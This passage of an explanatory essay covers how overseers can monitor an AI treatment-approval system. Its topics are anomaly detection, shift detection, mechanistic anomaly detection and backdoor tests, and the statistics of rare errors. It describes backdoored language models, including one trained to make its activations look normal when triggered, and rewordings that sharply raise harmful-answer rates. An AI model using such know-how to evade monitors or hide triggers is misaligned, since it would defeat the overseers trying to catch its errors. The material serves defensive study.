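The insurer has to build its scoring rule without using the comparison cases, as explained in *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on AI-generated designs. Otherwise the rule would fit those cases too well and make new ones look strange. The library of old requests must therefore be separate from the 9,999 comparison cases. The insurer also needs enough comparison cases. With only 500, the lowest possible p-value is 1 ÷ 501, or about 0.002, which is too high to meet the threshold.

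A threshold of 0.001 flags about 1,000 of a million ordinary decisions, averaged over all the comparison sets the insurer might have drawn. With one particular set of 9,999 cases, the yearly number of flags could easily be anywhere from 480 to 1,710, because it depends on how strange the ten strangest cases in the set are. Bates and colleagues also developed p-values whose guarantee applies to the particular set an overseer has.

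### Unusual or wrong

The best-known example of an unusual decision that was right comes from Go. In March 2016, in its second game against Lee Sedol, a top professional, the program AlphaGo played move 37 on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely play at that stage. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human choosing the move at about 1 in 10,000. Some commentators thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game and professionals came to admire the move. A monitor that flagged every move with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being chosen by a human would have flagged this one.

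The insurer's rulings can also be unusual or ordinary, and right or wrong. Suppose that 50 of its 1,000 flags mark errors:

| | Wrong | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 50, such as approving ten times the normal dose | 950, such as approving the correct drug for a very rare disease |
| Ordinary | 950, such as refusing a knee operation that the patient needs | 998,050, such as approving a routine blood test |

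Anomaly detection is useful here for deciding which files to read. Specialists who read the 1,000 flagged files would find 50 errors, whereas they would find only about one if they read 1,000 random files. But they would still miss 95% of the errors, because most look like ordinary rulings.

Overseers can't infer the error rate from the number of flags. If the system had always made 10,000 errors a year, the comparison cases would also contain ten times as many errors, and the same threshold would still produce about 1,000 flags. Even after confirming every flag, overseers would have to audit the unflagged rulings to find the error rate.

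Anomaly detection is weakest against a steady bias that was present from the start. Suppose the system has always wrongly refused physiotherapy to some patients over eighty. The comparison cases include the same refusals, so a new one looks normal. A bias that appears later will stand out at first, but it will start to look normal too if the insurer keeps adding recent rulings to the comparison set. Specialists could check all 9,999 comparison rulings and remove the errors, which would make wrong refusals more likely to stand out. But that check would be a full audit, which measures the error rate directly.

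Unusual behaviour is also an unreliable sign of error in robots. *TMT* (2026), a paper on finding hidden triggers in robots' control models, notes that repeated failures to grip an object can stand out from normal behaviour. But a robot may move plausibly while going after the wrong object, or look strange while doing an unfamiliar task correctly.

### Harmless and harmful shifts

A single unusual request may be a coincidence, but a long run of them suggests distribution shift. Statisticians call this covariate shift when only the mix of requests changes, and concept drift when only the correct answers to the same requests change.

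*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates changes in the cases and concept drift with a hypothetical hospital that uses AI to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the hospital starts to see more young adults, little harm follows, because the training data included plenty of them and their risk is low and easy to predict. If it starts to see patients much older than those in the training data, the predictions may become unreliable. A new strain of bacteria that is especially severe in children would be concept drift. The children's files might look the same as before, but the AI would underestimate their risk.

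An alarm that reacts to every change in the cases would go off for the young adults too. Many hospitals may have no alarm at all. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release. They add that tests for covariate shift assume the right answers haven't changed, which overseers usually can't verify without a separate test.

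### Looking for harm without the right answers

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a method meant to detect only the shifts in the data that make a model worse, without waiting for the right answers. The researchers trained a second model on old cases with known answers to predict how large the first model's error would be on each case. They chose a cut-off for the predicted error so that at least 80% of the old cases above it actually had large errors. In use, they tracked the share of new cases above the cut-off and raised an alarm when it was clearly higher than before.

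The second model can be useful without predicting errors precisely, because it only needs to rank risky cases above safe ones. In the main experiments, it explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors. Ranking cases by risk can be much easier than getting the answers right. For example, an image model performed badly on photographs of men with blond hair, and the second model only had to learn that such photographs were risky.

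The researchers created thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets, including house prices and bicycle hire. They removed some kinds of cases from the training data, so that the first model would be weak on them, and gradually brought those cases back. They also tried a simpler method that averaged the second model's predictions. They then tested both methods on US census data. For each state, they trained a model on data from 2014 to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and applied it to other states in years up to 2018.

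| Shifts and method | Harmful shifts caught | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, with a cut-off | 83% | 11% |
| Artificial, with an average | 67% | 41% |
| Census, with a cut-off | 48% | 2% |
| Census, with an average | 1% | 19% |

The census results are the better guide to real use, and in them the cut-off method missed about half of the harmful shifts. Its false alarms were very rare, so an overseer should take an alarm seriously but shouldn't assume that there is no harmful shift when the method raises no alarm.

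The insurer would find this method hard to apply because the second model has to learn from known errors, and an audit of 10,000 rulings finds about ten errors. That model also predicts errors from the request alone, so it can't detect concept drift while the requests stay the same, a limitation Solozobov found in card fraud.

Prinster and colleagues handle concept drift by using the correct answers when they arrive. They run two tests side by side, only one of which works without the answers. Both tests turn new cases into p-values, which should spread evenly between 0 and 1 if nothing has changed. A gambler then bets against the even spread, as in the audits that can stop at any time. One possible bet multiplies her money by 1.5 minus the p-value, so a strange case with a p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4 and an ordinary case with a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If the p-values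 are evenly spread, the average multiplier is 1 and she can't expect to gain.

The input test measures how strange each new case is. The answer test measures how far the model's prediction was from the right answer. Once the input test detects a change, the answer test gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. If the hospital now sees more young adults, it compares the model's errors mainly with its past errors on young adults. The two results together suggest what has happened:

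| Input test | Answer test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change | No alarm | The cases changed, harmlessly |
| Change | Alarm | The cases changed too much for the weights to correct |
| No change | Alarm | The right answers changed |

The researchers used data from a US survey of medical spending and introduced a harmless shift after 500 cases. A standard test raised an unnecessary alarm, but the weighted answer test didn't. When they changed the right answers instead, the weighted answer test took about 116 cases on average to raise the alarm, compared with 537 for an earlier method that tracked errors directly. It was also more than three times as fast on the two other datasets. However, the right answer followed each case immediately in these experiments, so the results include no delay from late outcomes.

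The first four versions of the paper left out an assumption that one theorem behind the method needs. Prinster and colleagues found the gap when they used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to review the theory. They added the assumption and say it doesn't affect their experiments.

### Ordinary answers for unusual reasons

When the treatment-approval system refuses a drug because the clinic's letterhead contains the word "research", the case may look ordinary. If the insurer receives many requests for the drug and the system refuses many of them, only the reason for this refusal is unusual.

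Paul Christiano proposed in 2022 that overseers look for such cases by examining the network's internals, an approach known as mechanistic anomaly detection. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) defines a mechanistic anomaly as a case where a model appears to do well, but for a different reason than usual. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes an ideal detector. An overseer would explain the model's good results on normal cases, then check whether the same explanation predicts a good result on the new case. If it doesn't, but the result looks good anyway, the model probably produced that result for a different reason.

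Researchers can't yet produce such explanations for large models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that current tools can identify which features are active in a network, but not which mechanisms are. Most detectors therefore use a rougher method. They record the network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a case) and measure how far these are from the activations on a set of trusted cases.

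One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how activations normally vary together. For example, two activations might both average 0, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. If both are at 1.5, the Mahalanobis distance from the average is about 1.5. If one is at 1.5 and the other at −1.5, the distance is about 6.7, although neither value is unusual by itself.

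### Models with a faulty rule

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced a way to test such detectors. Researchers train a model to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the question and to use a faulty rule of thumb when the name is Bob. They build a detector using only the model's activations on easy questions that name Alice, then test whether it can distinguish hard questions that name Bob from hard questions that name Alice. This setup resembles honest error more closely than most tests of this kind, because the model's wrong answers come from a bad method rather than deception.

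Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that detectors were simply noticing the name. They replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each and kept some names back for the test. Detection became worse, or at least no better, on every task but one. They then tried many detectors on two small language models, and measured how often a detector gave a random case from the Bob group a higher score than a random case from the Alice group. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. These are averages across detectors:

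| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

No detector worked well across all models and tasks. On three of its other tasks, Llama had never properly learned the faulty rule, so there was little to detect. It had learned the rule for populations and sentiment, but the detectors still did little better than guessing on those tasks. Different measures of the activations mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks, so running several together would add little.

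The detectors recognised the faulty rule about as well when it happened to give the right answer as when it gave a wrong one. One detector on Mistral scored 0.84 on questions where the rule gave the right answer and 0.81 on the others. An overseer could therefore learn that a model is using a bad rule before the rule does any harm, but couldn't assume that every flagged answer was wrong.

These scores also overstate how well the detectors would work at the insurer, where the threshold has to be strict. On Llama, the best detector that had seen only trusted cases averaged 0.76. Assuming bell curves like those used earlier for reviewers, it would catch only about 2% of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A detector that scored 0.98 would catch about 43%.

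### Planted triggers

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports scores of 0.98 and above with a different method. The method makes many small random changes to a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and tracks how the model's confidence in each answer changes. Suppose a model recognises two photographs as aeroplanes by their wings. A change that weakens its recognition of wings will lower its confidence in both answers. If it calls a third photograph an aeroplane because of a checkerboard pattern in the corner, its confidence in that answer will change separately. The method treats a case as an anomaly if the model's confidence in it doesn't rise and fall with its confidence in the trusted cases. This uses the model's own answer, so nobody needs to know the correct one.

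The researchers tested this mainly on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Backdoors suit experiments because the researcher knows exactly which cases contain the trigger. One language model gave a hostile reply whenever a short biography suggested that the user was a software engineer. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.55 on this model, hardly better than guessing, while the new method scored 0.98. In another case, the researchers had trained the model to make its activations look normal when the trigger was present. The Mahalanobis distance scored 0.66 and the new method scored 1.00.

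The method did worse on image models when triggers were rare in the training data. Keenan and colleagues rated each defence by how much it blocked the trigger without disrupting normal answers, on a scale where doing nothing scores 0.5. When 5% of the training images contained the trigger, their method scored 0.93 and the best rival scored 0.83. At 0.1%, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59. An accidental error that depends on something rare in the training data might be just as hard to find.

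The largest model in these tests had 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work on much larger ones. It also takes far more computing than measuring activations. Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a detector that needs less computing and using their method only on the cases it flags, but then their method would not check any anomalies that the first detector misses.

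The method also needs trusted cases in which the model gave the right answer for the right reason. The insurer's specialists can confirm a ruling, but they can't easily confirm how the network reached it. Suppose a clinic with "research" on its letterhead requests a treatment that really is experimental. The specialists would agree with the refusal and add the case to the trusted set, even if the system had refused only because of the letterhead. With enough such cases in the set, the method would classify refusing a request because of its letterhead as normal.

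## Errors that are rare and grave

The treatment-approval system makes about ten grave errors in a million rulings. Anomaly detection would probably miss most of them. The insurer also can't easily count them, because a careful audit of 10,000 rulings will probably find none.

### The rule of three

If a system makes a grave error on a share p of its rulings, and each ruling is independent of the others, then:

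chance that n rulings contain no grave error = (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 in 100,000 rulings is wrong, an audit of 10,000 rulings has about a 90% chance of containing no errors. A clean audit is therefore the likely result, and the insurer needs to know how much it proves.

Auditors can work out how high the rate could be before a clean audit became very unlikely, which usually means a chance of 5%. They set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for p. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is almost the same as e^(−np), and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so np has to be about 3. The result is known as the rule of three:

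highest plausible rate after n clean trials ≈ 3 ÷ n

If an audit of 10,000 rulings finds no grave errors, the highest plausible rate is 3 in 10,000, or 300 grave errors a year in a system that makes a million rulings. The true number is ten. An audit of this size can estimate the rate of common errors within a wide but usable range, but it gives only an upper limit for grave ones, in this case 30 times the true number.

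To show that the rate of grave errors is below 1 in 100,000, specialists would have to check 300,000 rulings and find none. If a panel takes a day to check each ruling, this would keep about 1,400 panels busy for a year. If the specialists catch only 60% of grave errors, they would have to check 500,000 rulings without finding one.

A system that meets the target can also fail the test. If it makes exactly 1 grave error in 100,000 rulings, it has only a 5% chance of making none in 300,000. A system twice as good would pass 22% of the time, and one ten times as good 74% of the time. The insurer can expect to prove that its system meets the target only if the system is far better than the target requires.

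### A million years of testing

Engineers met this limit in aircraft software long before they met it in AI. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a common requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

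*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long testing to such a standard would take. Its example is a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing, and even with 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

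Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten testing enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed the first few bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the rest take longer and longer to find. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini describe, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

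Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that can run quickly in tests. A system that receives one input a day and processes it in a tenth of a second could complete the equivalent test in 16 months. The treatment-approval system is more like this, since a computer could feed it 300,000 old files in a few days, but somebody would then have to decide whether 300,000 rulings were right. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, likewise argue that cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt is now whether the program that marks the results can be trusted.

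They also point out that their earlier paper set no numerical limit on how low a failure rate an overseer can establish, though many people cite it as proof that nobody can establish one below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The limit varies with the system, the evidence and how much testing the overseer can do.

### What 271 million miles show

The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. It found that cars would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate how reliably they avoid deaths and injuries. The test fleets of the time would have taken decades or centuries to drive that far.

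The rule of three gives the lower end of that range. Americans drive very roughly 100 million miles for each road death, so a self-driving car would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. If it caused 20% fewer deaths, it would need about 14 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing an improvement, with a 5% risk of a false positive.

Ten years later, one company has come close to the lower figure. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US urban areas, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance on similar streets. These counts follow from the differences and percentages it publishes:

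| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The evidence on injuries is very strong. Luck can't explain even the bottom row, which has three crashes. Three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of up to about nine over this distance, which would still be about 85% below the human figure.

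The same 271 million miles are still too few to show that a driverless fleet causes fewer deaths than human drivers, even if nobody dies. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three fatal crashes over that distance. If the fleet had none, the rule of three would put its highest plausible rate at 1.1 per 100 million miles, or about the human rate. The comparison is rough, because Waymo's human benchmark leaves out motorways and national figures don't. Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' caveat that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

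The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent US research body, examined about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers had, and 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though the sample was small. The researchers couldn't calculate rates for other companies because those companies don't publish their driverless mileage. IIHS's president said that the present data system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

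Waymo built most of this record while carrying paying passengers. Kalra and Paddock had said it was impossible to drive this many miles before releasing the cars to the public, and they have been right so far.

### When a few losses dominate the average

An average can look good because the worst losses haven't happened yet. Suppose that 990 of the insurer's yearly errors cost €2,000 each and the ten grave ones cost €1 million each, as far as money can measure them. The ordinary errors total about €2 million and the grave ones €10 million, so 1% of the errors cause 83% of the harm.

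The insurer tries to estimate this total from an audit of 10,000 rulings. Nine times in ten, the sample contains only ordinary errors, and the estimate is about €2 million a year. If the sample includes one grave error, the estimate is about €102 million. The true figure is €12 million, so hardly any audit of this size would come close to it.

An update that halved the ordinary errors but raised the grave ones from 10 to 15 would cut total errors from 1,000 to 510 but raise their cost from €12 million to €16 million.

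Some kinds of loss have no typical size, and statisticians call their distributions heavy-tailed. If losses ten times as large happen a fifth as often, however large they get, each tenfold step up in size adds twice as much to the total as the step before. An overseer can then infer little about the next loss from the largest so far. An insurer might face this problem if a single faulty update could affect one patient, a hundred, or every diabetic it insures. It could then learn little about its long-run average loss from twenty years without a large one.

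### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Overseers can learn about grave errors in several ways without waiting for them to happen, but each way depends on an assumption that testing alone can't confirm.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use near-failures to estimate the risk of actual failures. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a safe answer 9,999 times and a harmful one once. A tester can learn much more from the probability of a harmful answer, which varies from request to request, than from a single answer, which shows only pass or fail.

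The researchers found that the highest of these probabilities tends to rise with the number of requests. Each tenfold increase in requests shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability by a roughly constant factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 0.01% chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1% chance. The logarithm has halved, from −4 to −2. If it keeps halving, the riskiest of 10,000 requests will have a 10% chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 32%. A developer could make this forecast from 1,000 requests, even if every answer was safe.

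Jones and colleagues fitted such trends to the ten riskiest requests in each test set. In their main experiment, they generated 100,000 requests for instructions on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among as many as 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they give developers false confidence.

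The method assumes that later requests come from the same source as the tested ones, and that the trend continues beyond the data. The researchers tested it on up to about a thousand times as many requests as they had used to make the forecast. That range would let the insurer test 1,000 files and forecast for a million.

But some grave errors occur without warning signs. Each year the system wrongly refuses 200 requests from patients with both epilepsy and a pacemaker, but it may handle all other files safely. A sample of 1,000 files has an 82% chance of including none of those 200 requests, and the other files would show no trend to extrapolate, just as KataGo's ordinary games did not reveal its trouble with rings.

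### Making rare errors more common

Another approach is to look where grave errors are most likely. If all ten of the insurer's grave errors were among its 100,000 high-stakes requests, their rate there would be 1 in 10,000, and 30,000 clean rulings would be enough to rule out a higher rate, which is a tenth of the original work. The saving depends on there being no grave errors elsewhere, but refusing a scan for what seems to be ordinary back pain could be a grave error if the cause is a tumour.

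Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, change the model instead of the cases. They add a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activations, which makes harmful answers much more common. They sample answers from this altered model and then correct for the alteration:

estimated probability = average of (1 if harmful, 0 if not) × (answer's probability in the real model ÷ its probability in the altered model)

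Auditors use the same kind of weighting when they check some files more often than others. Suppose every harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely in the altered model. If 50 of 500 answers from that model are harmful, each counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer, so the estimated rate for the real model is 0.05 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. If the tester sampled 500 answers from the real model instead, there would be a 95% chance of seeing nothing harmful.

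The researchers' estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Their experiments also show how misleading a single answer can be. They sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. It gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them when it answered each request once, and to 74% at least once when it answered each 10,000 times. They also used the method on invented facts and flattery, which are closer to the insurer's concerns, but with only 20 questions for each.

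An accurate estimate for one request may not apply to another with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had a model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to make the wording more effective. On one question about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. The insurer receives each kind of request in thousands of different wordings.

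The method requires access to the model's parameters and a judge that can recognise a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues used AI judges, which make mistakes. The tester also needs examples of the bad behaviour to push the model towards it. These requirements are manageable for dangerous instructions, which people can recognise. They are much harder to meet for an error that no reviewer has noticed, because nobody has an example to start from and the judge would count the error as a correct answer.

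### Near misses

Overseers can also count near misses, which happen more often than disasters. Suppose the system wrongly refuses urgent treatment 200 times a year, and in 95% of those cases the patient's doctor appeals before the delay does permanent damage. The other ten cases are the grave errors. The insurer can estimate the 200 from an audit and the 5% from its appeal records, then multiply them.

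Similarly, in a mailing-list discussion, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Bishop (2016) proposed judging driverless cars by crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags will keep most crashes from killing anyone, whoever is driving. By his reading of the RAND figures, a million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars could cover by driving 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016) replied that the cars would have to meet the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers do.

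The method assumes a stable ratio between near misses and disasters, but Waymo's data show that the ratio can change. Human drivers have one serious crash for about every 18 injury crashes. At that rate, about ten of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have been serious, but only three were. The mix of crashes is different. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions, compared with about a sixth for human drivers, and crashes at intersections have almost disappeared.

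The estimate was too pessimistic in this case, but it could just as easily be too optimistic. If doctors came to trust the treatment-approval system and appealed only 90% of wrong refusals, the same 200 near misses would lead to 20 grave errors. The insurer's records might even look better, because it would receive fewer appeals.

### What overseers believed before the test

Engineers decide whether to release a critical system based on test results as well as their knowledge of how they built it and how similar systems have performed. Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, which combines such prior knowledge with test results, to work out how much each contributes.

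Littlewood and Strigini begin with an observer who has no prior beliefs about how often a system fails. After t hours without a failure, this observer should expect an even chance of another t hours without one. By the same formula, an insurer that knew only that 10,000 rulings were clean should put the chance of a grave error in the next million at 99%. An observer has to start with strong beliefs to be confident of a clean run far longer than the test. In one of their examples, the test lasts a thousand hours and the target is a million, so the observer has to believe before the test begins that the system can run for close to a million hours without failing.

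How much a clean audit helps also depends on how high the experts think the error rate would be if they are wrong. Suppose the insurer's experts are 90% sure that the system makes at most 1 grave error in a million rulings. If they think the alternative is a rate of 1 in 10,000, a clean audit of 10,000 rulings raises their confidence to 96%. If the alternative is 1 in 50,000, their confidence rises only to about 92%, because a system with that error rate would usually pass the audit too.

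A good track record is weaker evidence than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini consider a developer whose previous n systems all met the target. If we knew nothing about the developer's success rate beforehand, the chance that the next system will also meet the target is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), or 92% after ten successes. An 8% chance of missing the target is high when the target is one in a million, and the calculation assumes that the new system resembles the old ones. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that including prior evidence is realistic, since nobody would develop a driverless car without taking many precautions, but that confidence in the car after miles of safe driving still depends heavily on confidence in it beforehand.

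Simple parts are an exception. Engineers may have good reason to believe that a short program that checks for recorded allergies has no faults. Littlewood and Strigini treat this as a different kind of evidence from a low failure rate, and suggest that it could be particularly useful for long-lived systems. A program without faults won't fail, however many rulings it makes. A neural network that reads patients' files is far too complex for anyone to claim that it has no faults.

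### Low stakes and high stakes

Paul Christiano distinguishes between low-stakes and high-stakes settings. In a low-stakes setting, a few bad decisions do little harm, so overseers care only about how well the system does on average. They can keep checking samples of its decisions and retraining it on what they find, which lets them correct poor performance before the harm adds up. In a high-stakes setting, a single decision can do damage that later correction can't undo, so good average performance is not enough.

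Overseers in a low-stakes setting still have to recognise which of the sampled decisions were wrong. But they can tolerate some mistakes and learn from them, so they don't have to prove in advance that the system will never make a particular one.

How serious an error is depends on the circumstances as well as on the decision. Wrongly refusing a patient a scan is a low-stakes error if the patient's doctor can reverse it the same afternoon, but a grave one if an appeal takes four months. Some people therefore conclude that overseers should spend less effort proving that grave errors are rare and more effort making sure that no single error can be grave.

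Nuclear engineers have long worked this way. Littlewood and Strigini describe UK guidelines under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed more safety had to add separate mechanisms. Two mechanisms that each fail once in 10,000 demands would fail together once in 100 million demands if their failures were independent. But separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so the second mechanism should ideally be of a different kind. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini reported that the protection system of a proposed British reactor would have to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a requirement 100 times stricter than for an earlier one.

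### Reversals, caps and gradual rollout

The insurer could require a doctor to review every urgent refusal before it takes effect. Suppose the system refuses 10,000 of these high-stakes requests a year, the refusals include all ten grave errors, and each review takes half an hour. The reviews would require about three full-time doctors. If the doctors catch 60% of errors, they would prevent six of the ten grave ones.

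A cap limits how much damage the system can do before a person reviews its decisions. Suppose the insurer receives 300 requests for insulin a day and normally refuses about three. If a faulty update made the system refuse them all, a cap that sent every later request to a person after 20 refusals would protect the other 280 patients that day. The cap works even if nobody foresaw the fault. But it would not catch ten grave errors scattered over a year, because they would never come close to the limit.

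With a gradual rollout, an updated system handles a small share of requests at first. The table shows the chance that at least one grave error occurs in the first month, when the insurer could notice it:

| Grave errors after the update | Update handles 1% of requests | 10% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 57% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 57% | Over 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.8% | 8% | 57% |

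An update that made 1 grave error in 1,000 rulings would cause about 83 in its first month if it handled every request, but only about one if it handled 1%. Gradual rollout therefore protects well against a badly faulty update. It protects much less against the error rates in the bottom row, because a small share of requests provides few rulings in which to find errors, and the rule of three still applies.

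### What the limits cost

When a system outperforms its overseers, most limits on it hand some decisions to people who are worse at them. Doctors with a 2% false-alarm rate would object to about 200 of the 9,990 correct high-stakes refusals. If the insurer reversed all of those refusals, some patients would have operations that the system had rightly judged too dangerous. If 3% of the reversals did serious and permanent harm, the doctors would cause as many grave errors as they prevented. A specialist panel could settle the disputed cases in about a year's work, but urgent patients would have to wait.

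Holding back a good system also does harm. Waymo estimated that its cars were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days when they drove a little over four million miles a week. At that rate, keeping them off the road for a year would mean about 45 more such crashes. The estimate is the company's own, but it is consistent with the large reductions IIHS found. But Waymo expanded gradually, from Phoenix in 2020 to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. Without those early years on a small scale, nobody would have had the evidence that the cars were safer.

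The insurer can weigh the two risks if it can roughly estimate them. Suppose an update would halve all errors, and the insurer runs it on 1% of requests for a month and 10% for another before releasing it fully. The delay causes about 79 extra errors, of which slightly less than one, on average, is grave. If the update instead had a fault that caused 1 grave error in 1,000 rulings, the slow start would prevent about 82 grave errors in the first month. Counting only grave errors, the delay is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is above about 1%. Including ordinary errors would raise that threshold.

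Some decisions have no reversible option. If a patient may have a fast-growing tumour, neither operating nor waiting a month for a second opinion can be undone. The decision is high-stakes whichever mistake the insurer chooses to risk.

Limits also work only where someone has thought to put them. The insurer would probably require a doctor's approval before the system refuses a transplant, and let it refuse scans for back pain by itself. Most of those refusals would do no lasting harm, but if a patient's back pain came from a tumour, the system could refuse the scan without any doctor at the insurer seeing the file.
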